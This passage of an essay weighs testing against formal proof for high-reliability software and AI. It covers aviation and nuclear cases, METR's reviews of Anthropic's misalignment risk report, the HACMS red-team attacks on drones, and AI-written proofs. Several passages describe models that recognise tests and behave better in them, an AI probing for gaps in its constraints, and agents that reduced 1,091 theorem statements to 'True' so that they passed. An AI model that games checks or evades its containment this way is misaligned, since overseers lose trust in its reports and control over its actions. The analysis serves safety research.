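| Once a month | 16 days |

A system that acts once a month has about a 1.4% chance of acting in any ten-hour period, so it can fail about once in 14 million uses and still meet the requirement. By the 3/n rule, about 42 million trials without a failure would support that claim at 95% confidence. At ten trials a second, this would take about seven weeks.

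Butler and Finelli did not expect this to help with flight control, since nobody can choose how often a flight computer must act. Systems that act less often tend to do more work each time, so each trial lasts longer. The tester must also check that every answer is right, which may take longer than producing it.

For AI, the figures in the table are most encouraging for small components with a rare and simple task, such as a switch that must cut off a system's network access when an alarm sounds. A machine could run millions of trials and check each one. The decision to replace one AI with its successor is also rare, but each trial would involve building a successor and finding out whether its goals were intact. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take 300 successful trials. If each trial took two months, running them one after another would take fifty years.

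### From "untestable" to "prove it"

Butler and Finelli saw two options, relaxing the reliability requirement or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and found neither very appealing. They did not conclude that engineers must prove their software correct. They also pointed out that no experiment can show whether formal verification or voting works better at such low failure rates, because the comparison would need the same impossible tests. A choice between them has to rest on reasoning or on extrapolation from less reliable software.

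They warned that major disasters would almost certainly become more frequent unless design and verification methods changed greatly. The good record that Moy and Ledinot reported for avionics software, most of it tested rather than proved, does not support that prediction.

DO-178B, the aviation software standard of that period, set no numerical reliability requirement, on the grounds that no method of estimating the probability of remaining errors deserved enough confidence. It prescribed development practices instead, and its successor, DO-178C, permits proof but does not require it. Littlewood objects, much as Ladkin does, that nobody has shown that good practice is sufficient. Even if a method produced very reliable programs on average, a particular program could be worse than average.

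He distinguishes the reliability that engineers achieve from the reliability they can demonstrate beforehand. The good safety records of modern airliners vindicated the engineers' claims, but only after years of service. Even then, a fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years without a failure to support a rate of 10^-9 failures per hour at 95% confidence. Equally competent engineers have been wrong, as when the Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight in 1996.

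The builders of Sizewell B relaxed the reliability requirement for the plant's main protection software, which has about 100,000 lines of code. The original target was one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts judged that the tests, code analysis and development records supported only one in 1,000. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety case showed that this was enough. The plant also has a much simpler hard-wired system that can act if something goes wrong.

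Littlewood shows how a proof could help with such an arrangement. Nobody would believe a claim that the complex main system is perfect, but testers can estimate how often it fails. The backup may be simple enough to prove correct. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the backup has a fault despite the proof. The cautious assumption is that a faulty backup always fails when the main system does. If the existence of a fault in the backup is independent of whether the main system fails on a given demand, the chance that both fail is at most

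10^-4 × 10^-2 = 10^-6.

Testers could not show this figure directly in any reasonable time. Independence is also a much more plausible assumption here than with programs that vote, because a fault in the backup is a fixed property of its design, whereas the same input can be hard for two voting programs. The method needs a backup that can make the situation safe without doing everything the main system does, as when a backup shuts down a reactor.

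The calculation also shows why a proof alone would not give a figure of 10^-9. Littlewood allows a 1% chance that the proved system is faulty, and if a proof turns out to be wrong, nobody knows how often the system will fail. To claim a one-in-a-billion chance of failure from a proof, engineers would have to be almost that sure of the proof, its assumptions and the specification, or know that any remaining fault would rarely matter. They are no more able to measure either of these than the failure rate itself.

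So when tests cannot confirm a requirement, builders have alternatives to proving their system correct. They can add a backup, accept weaker evidence, claim less or decide not to use the system. Aviation accepted weaker evidence and did well. But if aircraft software had been worse than its makers believed, accidents would have revealed this, and the authorities could have grounded the aircraft. Developers of an AI that nobody can correct would not have that chance, so aviation's success gives them little reason to rely on good practice alone.

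### Machine learning in physical systems

Engineers can at least write down what a flight control program should do, but the nearest thing to a specification for a machine learning system is a set of training examples. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) examines the consequences for automated cars, medical robots and power grids. It describes the field at the end of 2024 and does not focus on chatbots.

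Safety-critical systems commonly need an error rate of 10^-9. The committee compares this with the best image-recognition program of the time, which labelled 97% of the pictures in a standard collection correctly, an error rate 30 million times higher. The comparison is rough, since mislabelling a photograph usually harms nobody and a self-driving car takes many images of each pedestrian before reaching them. But the committee does not think existing machine-learning methods alone can close the gap.

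Its suggestions mostly concern the system around the program. A car can carry radar and laser sensors in case its cameras fail, though this helps less if the sensors often fail together, for instance in heavy rain. The program can also estimate its own uncertainty, so that the car slows down when it is unsure. One technique gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 99%. Engineers have to calibrate such estimates for the conditions in which the system will operate, and a 1% chance of error is still far above 10^-9.

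According to the committee, current machine-learning components fall short because they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. Developers assume that the training data vary in every way that matters, and nobody can check this before deployment. The training data for a car's software may include millions of pedestrians but none carrying a large mirror. Ordinary software can also receive unexpected inputs, but an engineer can often read the code to find out how it will handle them.

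The National Academies report says that existing verification methods cannot feasibly give meaningful safety guarantees for "foundation models", the very large networks behind today's chatbots, and the committee doesn't offer proof as the solution for them. It does want to shift the burden of proof, so that manufacturers have to show that a system is safe enough before it comes into broad use, instead of waiting for investigators to study the accidents.

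### Test results that do not carry over

Butler and Finelli's calculations show that the time available limits how much a tester can learn. An AI developer can partly escape this limit by running many copies of a model at once, since they cost much less than copies of an aircraft's computers. A million copies would accumulate ten billion hours in about fourteen months. For AI, the number of hours matters less than whether the tests resemble later use and whether anyone can recognise a failure.

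Littlewood writes that nobody can yet test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it will be in another. The martingale exchange on MIRI's work ended with much the same objection. The National Academies committee adds that most learning methods rely on conditions staying the same and break down when conditions change, as inevitably happens in real use. An AI's conditions of use also change when it gains new abilities or wider permissions. Ten billion hours of answering questions provide little evidence of how a model will act when it controls a company's computers.

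Some models can also tell when they are being tested. The 3/n rule assumes that the system behaves in a trial as it would in real use. Suppose a model passes 10,000 trials but recognises 90% of them as tests and behaves better in those. Only the other 1,000 trials are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so they support an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate, not the 0.03% that 10,000 trials would otherwise support. If the model recognises every trial, passing them all puts no upper limit on its failure rate in real use. The tester usually doesn't know what proportion the model recognises, and running more tests of the same kind would not help. A flight computer doesn't have this problem, because it processes the same inputs in the same way in the laboratory and in the air.

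If Littlewood's caution about repairs applies to a corrected line of code, it applies more strongly to a successor with new weights, since training can alter behaviour throughout a model. The National Academies committee notes that small changes to the training data or the model's parameters can have very large effects. Most safety rules for particular industries already require makers to test and recertify a system after changes, and the committee expects machine learning to need more such rules. But nobody could retest and recertify an AI that changed itself many times a second.

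Butler and Finelli assume a constant failure rate, and say in a footnote that a changing rate would require even more testing. The tester would have to put the system into the state it would reach at each stage of its mission and test it there with random inputs. This is slow but possible for a flight computer, because an engineer can reproduce the state it will be in after seven hours. But nobody can test the thousandth version of a self-modifying AI before the earlier versions have built it. By then, if the changes have gone wrong, people may no longer be able to correct it.

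### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies have not yet agreed on how to measure the risk that people lose control of a model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on various tests of whether models behave as intended, but that it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Butler and Finelli knew what would count as a failure and lacked only the time to observe one, whereas for AI, what counts as a failure is also in dispute.

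The most detailed attempts are the companies' own assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, considers the danger that a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company states its conclusions in words rather than failure rates, calling it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this judgement on experience with earlier models, knowledge of how training works, and tests. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

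The 3/n rule indicates roughly how much experience with earlier models can show. Suppose a developer had trained twenty models and none was severely misaligned. The developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of models trained in the same way would be severely misaligned (with so few trials, the exact limit is slightly below 3/n). Developers also change their methods between models, and they may have failed to notice misalignment in earlier ones. Anthropic has other evidence, and much of it may be good, but it cannot come from a long run of similar cases.

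METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of Anthropic's assessment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

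The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. These terms gave the reviewers much less power than an independent assessor in industry, who can keep a product out of service.

Limited ability is a sensible reason to consider a model safe. If a model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan, it matters much less whether tests have revealed its aims. But this reasoning depends on testers having measured the model's abilities correctly, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. The reasoning also doesn't extend to more capable successors, which recursive self-improvement would keep producing.

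In November, METR published a further review, using much more information from Anthropic, of the danger from AI that automates AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The more AI research such models can do, the sooner they may produce successors to which the argument from limited ability no longer applies.

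## Attackers who search for the flaw

A failure rate describes how often a system fails on random inputs, but an attacker chooses the inputs. If a program fails on one input in a billion and receives ten random inputs a second, it will run for about three years on average before it fails, while an attacker who knows a bad input can make it fail immediately.

An attacker needs only a fault that they can find and trigger, however rarely it would appear in ordinary use. Littlewood described IBM faults so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years, but an attacker might find these as useful as common ones. A long record of clean trials gives little evidence about whether such faults exist. A proof covers every input in its specification, including those an attacker would pick.

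An attacker also changes how much protection a backup provides. For a tested main system with a proved backup, Littlewood calculated a chance of one in a million or less that both would fail. But an attacker who controls the demands can choose one that defeats the main system. If a faulty backup fails on the same demand, as Littlewood cautiously assumes, the chance that both fail is 1%. That is ten thousand times higher, and it depends entirely on how sure the engineers are that the backup has no faults.

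Random guessing is as slow for attackers as for testers, but attackers can find a fault faster by studying the design, so the value of a clean test record depends on how skilled they are. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) contrasts the random failures that safety engineers traditionally plan for with an "intelligent and informed adversary who can drive a system into its failure modes". A security proof has to include an attacker model, which lists what this adversary can see and do, and the theorem holds only against attackers who fit that model.

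### An attack on a helicopter in flight

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), whose researchers used proofs to protect vehicles from hackers who exploit software errors. They worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. They assumed that attackers knew everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. They also assumed that the hardware worked correctly. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can use them against many vehicles at once.

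DARPA first hired a "red team" of professional penetration testers to try to break into the unmodified vehicles. In six weeks, they found serious flaws in all of them. They took over the quadcopter in flight, and could also have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the developers of the seL4 kernel.

The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines of code, and proved three properties of the whole vehicle. Its programs never misuse memory, which removes a large class of attacks. It discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. Any valid message that reaches it will eventually affect the motors, though this doesn't cover jamming, which stops messages from arriving. The red team spent another six weeks on the new version, again with the source code, and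 could not break in.

Engineers can rarely replace all the software on a vehicle, so in the next phase the researchers added a formally unverified camera program and used seL4 to separate it from the critical software. They gave the red team administrator rights inside the camera's compartment, as if the team had already broken in, and let it run any code there. The red team destroyed the camera program but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight.

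In February 2017 the helicopter faced a similar attack in flight, with a safety pilot on board. The attack came from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick that someone had inserted during maintenance. It compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course and the pilot never touched the controls.

By then the researchers had also given the helicopter a proved "geofence", which overrides the other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. The geofence is a guard, a small, separately assured component that checks or overrides a larger one that nobody has proved safe. Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, described a related design in an interview with MIRI, in which a simple controller monitors a complex one and, if anything goes wrong, takes over and flies the aircraft home or lands it. Klein called this a good first step that would not work for everything.

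The results are impressive, but other things besides proof had changed between the red team's attempts. The original quadcopter had no security, so requiring credentials would have been enough to stop some attacks. The whole helicopter was also never proved secure. Engineers had separate proofs, such as those about the kernel and its configuration, and connected them to the safety of the flight by informal argument. The networking code was ordinary C, which the engineers accepted because a hacker who controlled it would still see only encrypted messages.

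The red team's failure is a test result that covers only those people and those weeks. In *The Great Security Update*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kathleen Fisher, who led the programme, says that several years later hackers at the DEF CON conference also failed to break into the quadcopter. She thinks someone probably still could, most likely through the hardware.

HACMS is the clearest case so far of people turning to proof because of attackers. The Common Criteria, the only one of the four standards to require proofs, fit this pattern too, since they are meant for products that face deliberate attack. But HACMS was publicly funded research, and Fisher and colleagues expected full proofs to remain too expensive for some industries unless regulation, liability or insurance required them. DARPA (2025) reports that parts of the US government and of the defence and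 commercial industries have since adopted the tools. Yet in the podcast Fisher compares most of today's software to a house with its doors and windows wide open, which suggests that attackers are a good reason to use proofs but that most builders have not acted on it.

### Attacks that the proofs did not cover

Cryptographers have been proving theorems about attackers since at least the 1970s, and their record shows how such theorems fall short. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) divides a security proof into a description of the system, a definition of the attacker, a set of assumptions, and the proof itself. An error in any of these can allow an attack.

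In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that decrypting messages in his system without the key was as hard as factoring a very large number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. As MIRI recounts, Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system became much easier to break if an attacker could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. The theorem was correct, but it applied only to attackers who never see the user decrypt anything. The proof itself showed that anyone who could decrypt messages could also factor the number, so a user who decrypts messages on request gives an attacker a way to factor it.

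Proofs can also leave out some of what an attacker can observe. They usually describe a system by its inputs and outputs, but a real computer also takes time, uses power and gives off radiation, and these side channels can reveal something about its secrets. Koblitz and Menezes describe how this happened with the protocol that protects web connections. In 2001 a cryptographer proved a simplified version of its encryption secure and assured users that current implementations were safe. Two years later others used details he had left out, including timing, to recover parts of messages. The protocol's designers reduced the timing difference and judged what remained too small to exploit. In 2011 another group proved the new version secure, provided that the system didn't reveal why it had rejected a message. By 2013 researchers had found a way to exploit the remaining timing difference.

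Cryptographers have tried to include side channels in the model by assuming that no more than, say, half of a secret key leaks. Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can guarantee such a limit, because leakage depends on how a device is built and how close the attacker gets.

Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. One example is a signature scheme from 2007 that MIRI cites but misidentifies as OMS, or ordered multisignatures. Boldyreva, Gentry and colleagues (2007), in *Ordered Multisignatures and Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signatures, with Applications to Secure Routing*, presented two schemes, and OMS was the first. Hwang, Lee and Yung (2009), in *Universal Forgery of the Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signature Scheme*, broke the second by showing that anyone could forge signatures on any message. The second scheme was secure only if a new mathematical problem was hard to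 solve. Its designers had offered a proof that the problem was hard, at least for attackers who use only certain general methods, but the proof was wrong and the problem turned out to be easy.

A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty step, but it would not have helped Rabin or prevented the timing attacks, because the theorems in those cases were true. Koblitz and Menezes list ten other important security claims with flawed proofs. Seven of these proofs appeared at the field's two most prestigious conferences, and the first flaw went unnoticed for seven years.

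Rowhammer is an attack that alters a memory cell without writing to it. It exploits the false assumption that neighbouring cells do not affect one another. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that rapid changes to the cells on either side can disturb the one between them. HACMS would not have covered this attack because it assumed correct hardware.

Rowhammer also undermines a defence of the early argument for proofs. A supporter had proposed proving that an AI's program would survive any single hardware fault, since two independent faults would almost never coincide. This reasoning works for accidental faults, such as those caused by cosmic rays. But an attacker who can cause one fault can also cause two, so the faults are not independent and their probabilities cannot be multiplied.

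The proofs are still useful. Fisher and colleagues describe a study of bugs in compilers, which translate source code into instructions for the processor. By 2011, the researchers had found 325 bugs by testing compilers on randomly generated programs. One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which its developer had proved correct. Its few bugs were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the hardware model that the proof relied on. Six years of computing time revealed no wrong translations in the proved part. But an attacker who knows which parts have been proved can go straight to the rest. Koblitz and Menezes make the same point about cryptography, where adversaries can learn from a published theorem which kinds of attack would waste their effort.

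### HAWK and the flood of software flaws

In 2026 AI made searching for flaws much cheaper. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. An international team that included researchers from Leiden had developed HAWK, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The scheme was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, supervised by a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

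The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its original security, which removed much of its appeal. Nobody had put HAWK into use. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day.

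HAWK's security depended on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could mount an attack. HAWK's security therefore relied on the assumption that nobody could find such a symmetry, which mathematicians had not settled. Two years of review had failed to show that the assumption was false, but the model did so by finding a symmetry.

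Anthropic reports that the same model could also find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of ordinary software its researchers pointed it at, including several major cryptographic libraries. The company says language models now find so many bugs that the people who check and fix them struggle to keep up. The number of known flaws depends on how hard people look, so a rise in that number doesn't necessarily mean software has become worse.

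Many software flaws are programming errors of the kind that the HACMS researchers excluded by proof, and the case for doing so grows stronger as these errors become easier to find. HAWK shows a limit of proof, because practical encryption and signature schemes depend on problems that cryptographers believe, but cannot prove, are hard. That belief has relied on years of expert scrutiny. If a model can find in days a flaw that experts missed for years, that scrutiny is weaker evidence than it seemed, and no available proof can replace it. However, defenders can use the same models, and Anthropic expects AI review to lead to stronger standards.

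### Outsiders and the AI itself

Outside attackers may try to steal an AI system's weights or misuse it. Much of the defence against theft is ordinary computer security, and the HACMS methods apply to it directly. *Provably safe systems* points out that the requirement that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials is quite easy to specify formally. Misuse is harder to prevent by proof because nobody has an equally exact specification of what a chatbot must refuse. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a result that training that makes unwanted behaviour rarer without eliminating it leaves a model vulnerable to people who search for a prompt that triggers it.

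The other possible attacker is the AI itself, if it looks for gaps in the constraints people have placed on it. The early argument for proofs was mostly about an AI with good goals that accidentally damages them while editing itself. A fixed chance of error at each step is a reasonable model of such accidents, but not of an adversary. Proofs that good goals are preserved would help avoid the adversarial case altogether, since an AI that wants to stay within its limits doesn't look for ways around them. Proofs about the constraints are for the case where nobody can be sure what the AI wants.

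The nearest precedent for such barriers is the helicopter's camera compartment, where hostile code had full control but could not affect anything outside. However, the helicopter did not need its camera to fly safely. The compromised camera could at worst send false data, and formally verified software elsewhere limited what that data could affect. People want an advanced AI so that they can act on its output, and a barrier that blocks every forbidden channel can still let bad advice or faulty code through a permitted one. The seL4 developers also warn that their approach becomes less useful if the system's architecture changes while it runs, or if security depends on large components that people must trust. Both conditions might apply to a self-improving AI.

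Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof can withstand an adversary more capable than its designers. Their reasoning runs as follows.

1. A computer has a finite number of states. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, a safety property that has no proof can therefore be violated in some way.
2. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and will use it if the AI is malicious or a malicious person controls it.
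3. Other evidence of safety is unreliable, because an adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs.
4. No AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

The first step concerns whether a proof exists, not whether anyone has found it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system without a known proof may still be safe. Its users, though, would have no guarantee.

Cryptography poses a more serious difficulty. Anyone can in principle break a cipher with a 128-bit key by trying all 2^128 keys, so no proof can show that breaking it is impossible. People rely on such ciphers because the search would take far too long. Tegmark and Omohundro's own plan uses cryptographic signatures to control what hardware may do, so it also depends on problems being hard to solve. HAWK's designers made a similar assumption that failed.

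The usual reply to Tegmark and Omohundro is that a more capable adversary would look for an unproved assumption instead of attacking the theorem. Byron Cook, who leads work on formal proof at Amazon, says in the podcast interview that there are "always assumptions all the way down". A proof about a program assumes that the processor is correct, and proving that requires assumptions about physics. On this view, engineers can become more confident but never certain.

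Tegmark and Omohundro anticipate part of this reply. They want proofs to extend to the hardware, with precise models of what an adversary can do and devices that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. Ideally, designers would prove that such a device detects every physically possible attack. This approach would have been a reasonable response to Rowhammer once it was known, but before then designers would probably have left it off their list of possible attacks. An AI that understood the hardware better than its designers might find other attacks they had missed.

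An attacker needs only one of a proof's important assumptions to be false. If a proof depends on 20 independent assumptions, each with a 99% chance of being true, there is an 18% chance that at least one is false. If inputs arrive by chance, a false assumption may never matter. The chance of catastrophe when the safety argument is unsound, written P(X|not A) in the formula that Ord and colleagues used for colliders, could then be small. A capable adversary looking for the false assumption pushes that chance towards 1.

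Proved barriers are therefore most valuable around an AI that is no better than a good red team at finding such mistakes. They remove whole classes of attack, and the AI may not be capable of the rest. The more an AI surpasses the people who wrote a proof's assumptions, the less that proof can be worth.

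## How large a system can be proved

seL4, the kernel that confined the helicopter's hostile camera program, is also the usual measure of how much code engineers can prove correct. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware directly. Gerwin Klein told MIRI in 2014 that seL4 had about 10,000 lines of C, while Linux had a few million. This comparison seems to support critics of the argument for proofs, who say that industries prove only small systems correct.

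seL4 is small because its designers left out everything that could run elsewhere. The kernel shares out processor time and memory, passes messages between programs and controls which programs may communicate. Device drivers, file systems and networking run outside it as ordinary programs, and its proof doesn't cover them. Even so, *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the cost at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, three million lines of Linux would take about 7,000 person-years.

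The main theorem is that the C code does only what a simpler, abstract specification of the kernel allows, provided that the hardware and some unproved low-level code behave as assumed. Once Klein's team had proved this, later theorems took much less work. For example, they proved integrity, which means that a program cannot alter data it has no permission to alter, using only the abstract specification. Integrity then holds for the C code too, because code that follows the specification preserves this kind of property. Klein said this took a twentieth of the effort of the original proof, which would be about one person-year.

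Engineers can also divide a large system so that only a small part needs a proof. Klein imagines a device with a log that no other program may overwrite. Proving this separately for every program that can write files might be infeasible. A designer can instead put a small filter in front of the file system, have it refuse requests to write to the log, and prove the filter correct. The kernel then has to guarantee that no program can bypass the filter.

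The number of lines is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. One project that used the B method produced 158,000 lines of Ada, about 18 times as much code as seL4, but its engineers wrote the program and its proof together. The difficulty also depends on the strength of the theorem. In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Kathleen Fisher points out that Java's type checker proves something about every program it accepts, for instance that the program never tries to add a number to a function. Programmers get this guarantee without special effort because the property is weak. Proving that a program does exactly what it should has traditionally required people with doctorates.

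### Code that nobody designed for proof

Klein thought nobody was likely to attempt a proof on seL4's scale for code not designed for proof, because it would cost too much, though he said this could change in five to ten years. He also disliked such "post-mortem verification" in principle, because a team that finds a serious problem after everything else is finished may be unable to fix it. In his experience, planning for proof from the start also led to better designs.

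The change came slightly after the ten years ended in 2024. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* still showed why language models struggled with this work by using a theorem from seL4's proofs that human experts had proved in three steps. By October, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, had described a proof of xv6, a teaching kernel that was not designed for verification.

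xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, slightly less than seL4, but it includes a file system and device drivers and runs on several processors at once. The two researchers, who work at MIT, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to write about 1.6 million lines of proof. They needed 102 days, including the time to develop their method. If both worked every day, that is about seven person-months, roughly a thirty-fifth of the effort that went into seL4. The comparison is rough, since they built on a formal model of the processor and other tools that earlier researchers had developed.

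Their main theorem limits what may appear on the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system may print only that or one of a list of errors, however the processors' actions interleave. The theorem also covers power failures at any moment. It doesn't guarantee that anything will appear, so the researchers ran the system to check that it responds. They did not prove that one program cannot leak data to another. They found 11 bugs in xv6, fixed them and changed little else, so in this case Klein's worry about late discoveries turned out to be unfounded.

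Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project that produced far more proof, 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Working with Theorem, a formal methods company, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Nobody wrote a separate specification, according to *Pre-QED* (2026). Each library already had "fuzz harnesses", small programs that feed it automatically generated inputs and report any crash, and Claude proved that these harnesses never fail.

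Most of these theorems are therefore fairly weak. They rule out crashes and misuse of memory, although some harnesses also check other properties, such as that compressing and then decompressing data restores the original. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantees cover only those entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of the processor and operating system. Even so, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard. That theorem is more demanding, and it was possible because the standard already described what the code should do.

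In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the core of the CompCert compiler, which already had a proof, from one proof assistant, Rocq, to another, Lean. The first version of CompCert had taken about three person-years, and the version they moved was over three times as long. One expert directing AI agents finished the work in about six weeks. The agents used at least 83.5 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages to them gave technical direction. The researchers then had an agent modify the compiler to produce faster programs, and within 24 hours the agent had built 106 variants with complete proofs.

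The specification came from CompCert, so the agents only had to copy it, but an early audit found that they had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to the single word "True". Lean accepted the proofs of these statements because "True" has a trivial but valid proof. Other agents found the errors by comparing the new statements with the originals.

| Program | Size of the code | Lines of proof | Source of the specification |
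|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | Its developers |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million | The two researchers |
| 123 libraries | About 18,000 machine instructions per program | 180 million in total | Existing tests |
| CompCert in Lean | 391,963 lines, including the proofs | Included in the code | The original CompCert |

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had verified the main cryptographic protections of Signal, a messaging service that many people use every day. The agents wrote over three million lines of Lean for the proof, which extends down to the machine instructions (Kohli and Chaudhuri, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, 2026). Signal is also working on a public project to verify its protocol, in partnership with the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, according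 to slides from Lean FRO (2026). Max Tegmark, co-author of *Provably safe systems*, represents the foundation on the project.

AI has thus made proofs much cheaper, including proofs of code that nobody designed to be proved, but the size of a single proved program has changed much less. xv6 compiles to 8,725 machine instructions, and a typical program in Anthropic's project is only about twice that size. The 123 libraries together contain a lot of code, but each theorem concerns one way of using one library. Nobody in these projects proved a single system as large as Linux.

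The proofs have also grown longer relative to the code. seL4 needed about 23 lines of proof for each line of C, and xv6 needed about 240, partly because its proof covers the hardware in much more detail. Proofs that long would have been impractical when people wrote them by hand, but length matters less now because nobody has to read them. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that it does no harm if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

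### An AI that supplies the proofs

In 2005 Yudkowsky hoped that an AI with a mathematician's powers of deduction could supply the proofs itself, and AI has since become much better at mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical papers written by AI. Wang and colleagues note that these include a proof, with a version in Lean, of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, describes a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's AI wrote in 13 million lines of Lean. Checking it took a computer with 96 processor cores.

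AI saves a lot of human effort here too. Fifteen people spent six years on a machine-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, an important result in group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Han (2026), in the newspaper *China Science Daily*, reports that an AI system called FormaTheoria proved this theorem and three others that build on it in about seven months. The proofs total 994,000 lines of formal mathematics.

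People had to choose the intermediate results in the chip proofs that Yudkowsky took as his model, but in the CompCert project the agents chose those results themselves and devised the proof strategies. The xv6 researchers still planned the overall approach in detail and helped design the layers of the proof. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their article.

People also have to understand what the AI has proved. According to Xena, the company Axiom has used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which has one of the longest proofs in mathematics. To know exactly what the theorem means, a reader must go through about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some mistakes in a statement are easy to notice because every attempt to prove it fails. For example, a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. But if a statement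 is weaker than its author intended, the proof may succeed without anyone noticing the mistake. About 38 of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

These results answer much of the objection that proofs take too much work. Yudkowsky, however, hoped for an AI that would prove its own rewrites correct. Models can now write proofs about software, but those proofs cover ordinary code, not the trained weights that give the models their abilities.

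### Proofs about trained weights

The code that runs a neural network is fairly short and mostly multiplies and adds. AI agents could probably prove that it does this arithmetic correctly. But the same theorem would hold if someone replaced all the weights with random numbers, so it would provide no information about how the model behaves.

Neural-network verifiers are programs that prove properties of a network with particular weights, usually that it is robust to small changes in its input. For a given photograph, for example, the verifier tries to prove that no pixel changes smaller than a certain amount will alter the network's answer.

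Suppose a tiny network receives one number x, the brightness of a picture, and labels the picture a stop sign if its score is above zero. Each of its two units calculates a number and outputs it if positive, or 0 otherwise. The first calculates 2x − 1 and the second 1 − 2x, and the score is 0.3 minus both outputs. At a brightness of 0.5, the score is 0.3. To prove that changes of up to 0.1 don't alter the label, the verifier must consider every x from 0.4 to 0.6.

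1. Over this range, each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.2.
2. Subtracting both maximum values gives a score of −0.1, so this rough calculation does not prove that the label stays the same.
3. The verifier therefore considers two cases. If x is at most 0.5, the first unit outputs 0, so the score is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.
4. If x is at least 0.5, the second unit outputs 0, and the score is again at least 0.1. The label is therefore the same for every x in the range.

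Each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers use rough bounds to eliminate most of these cases, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially.

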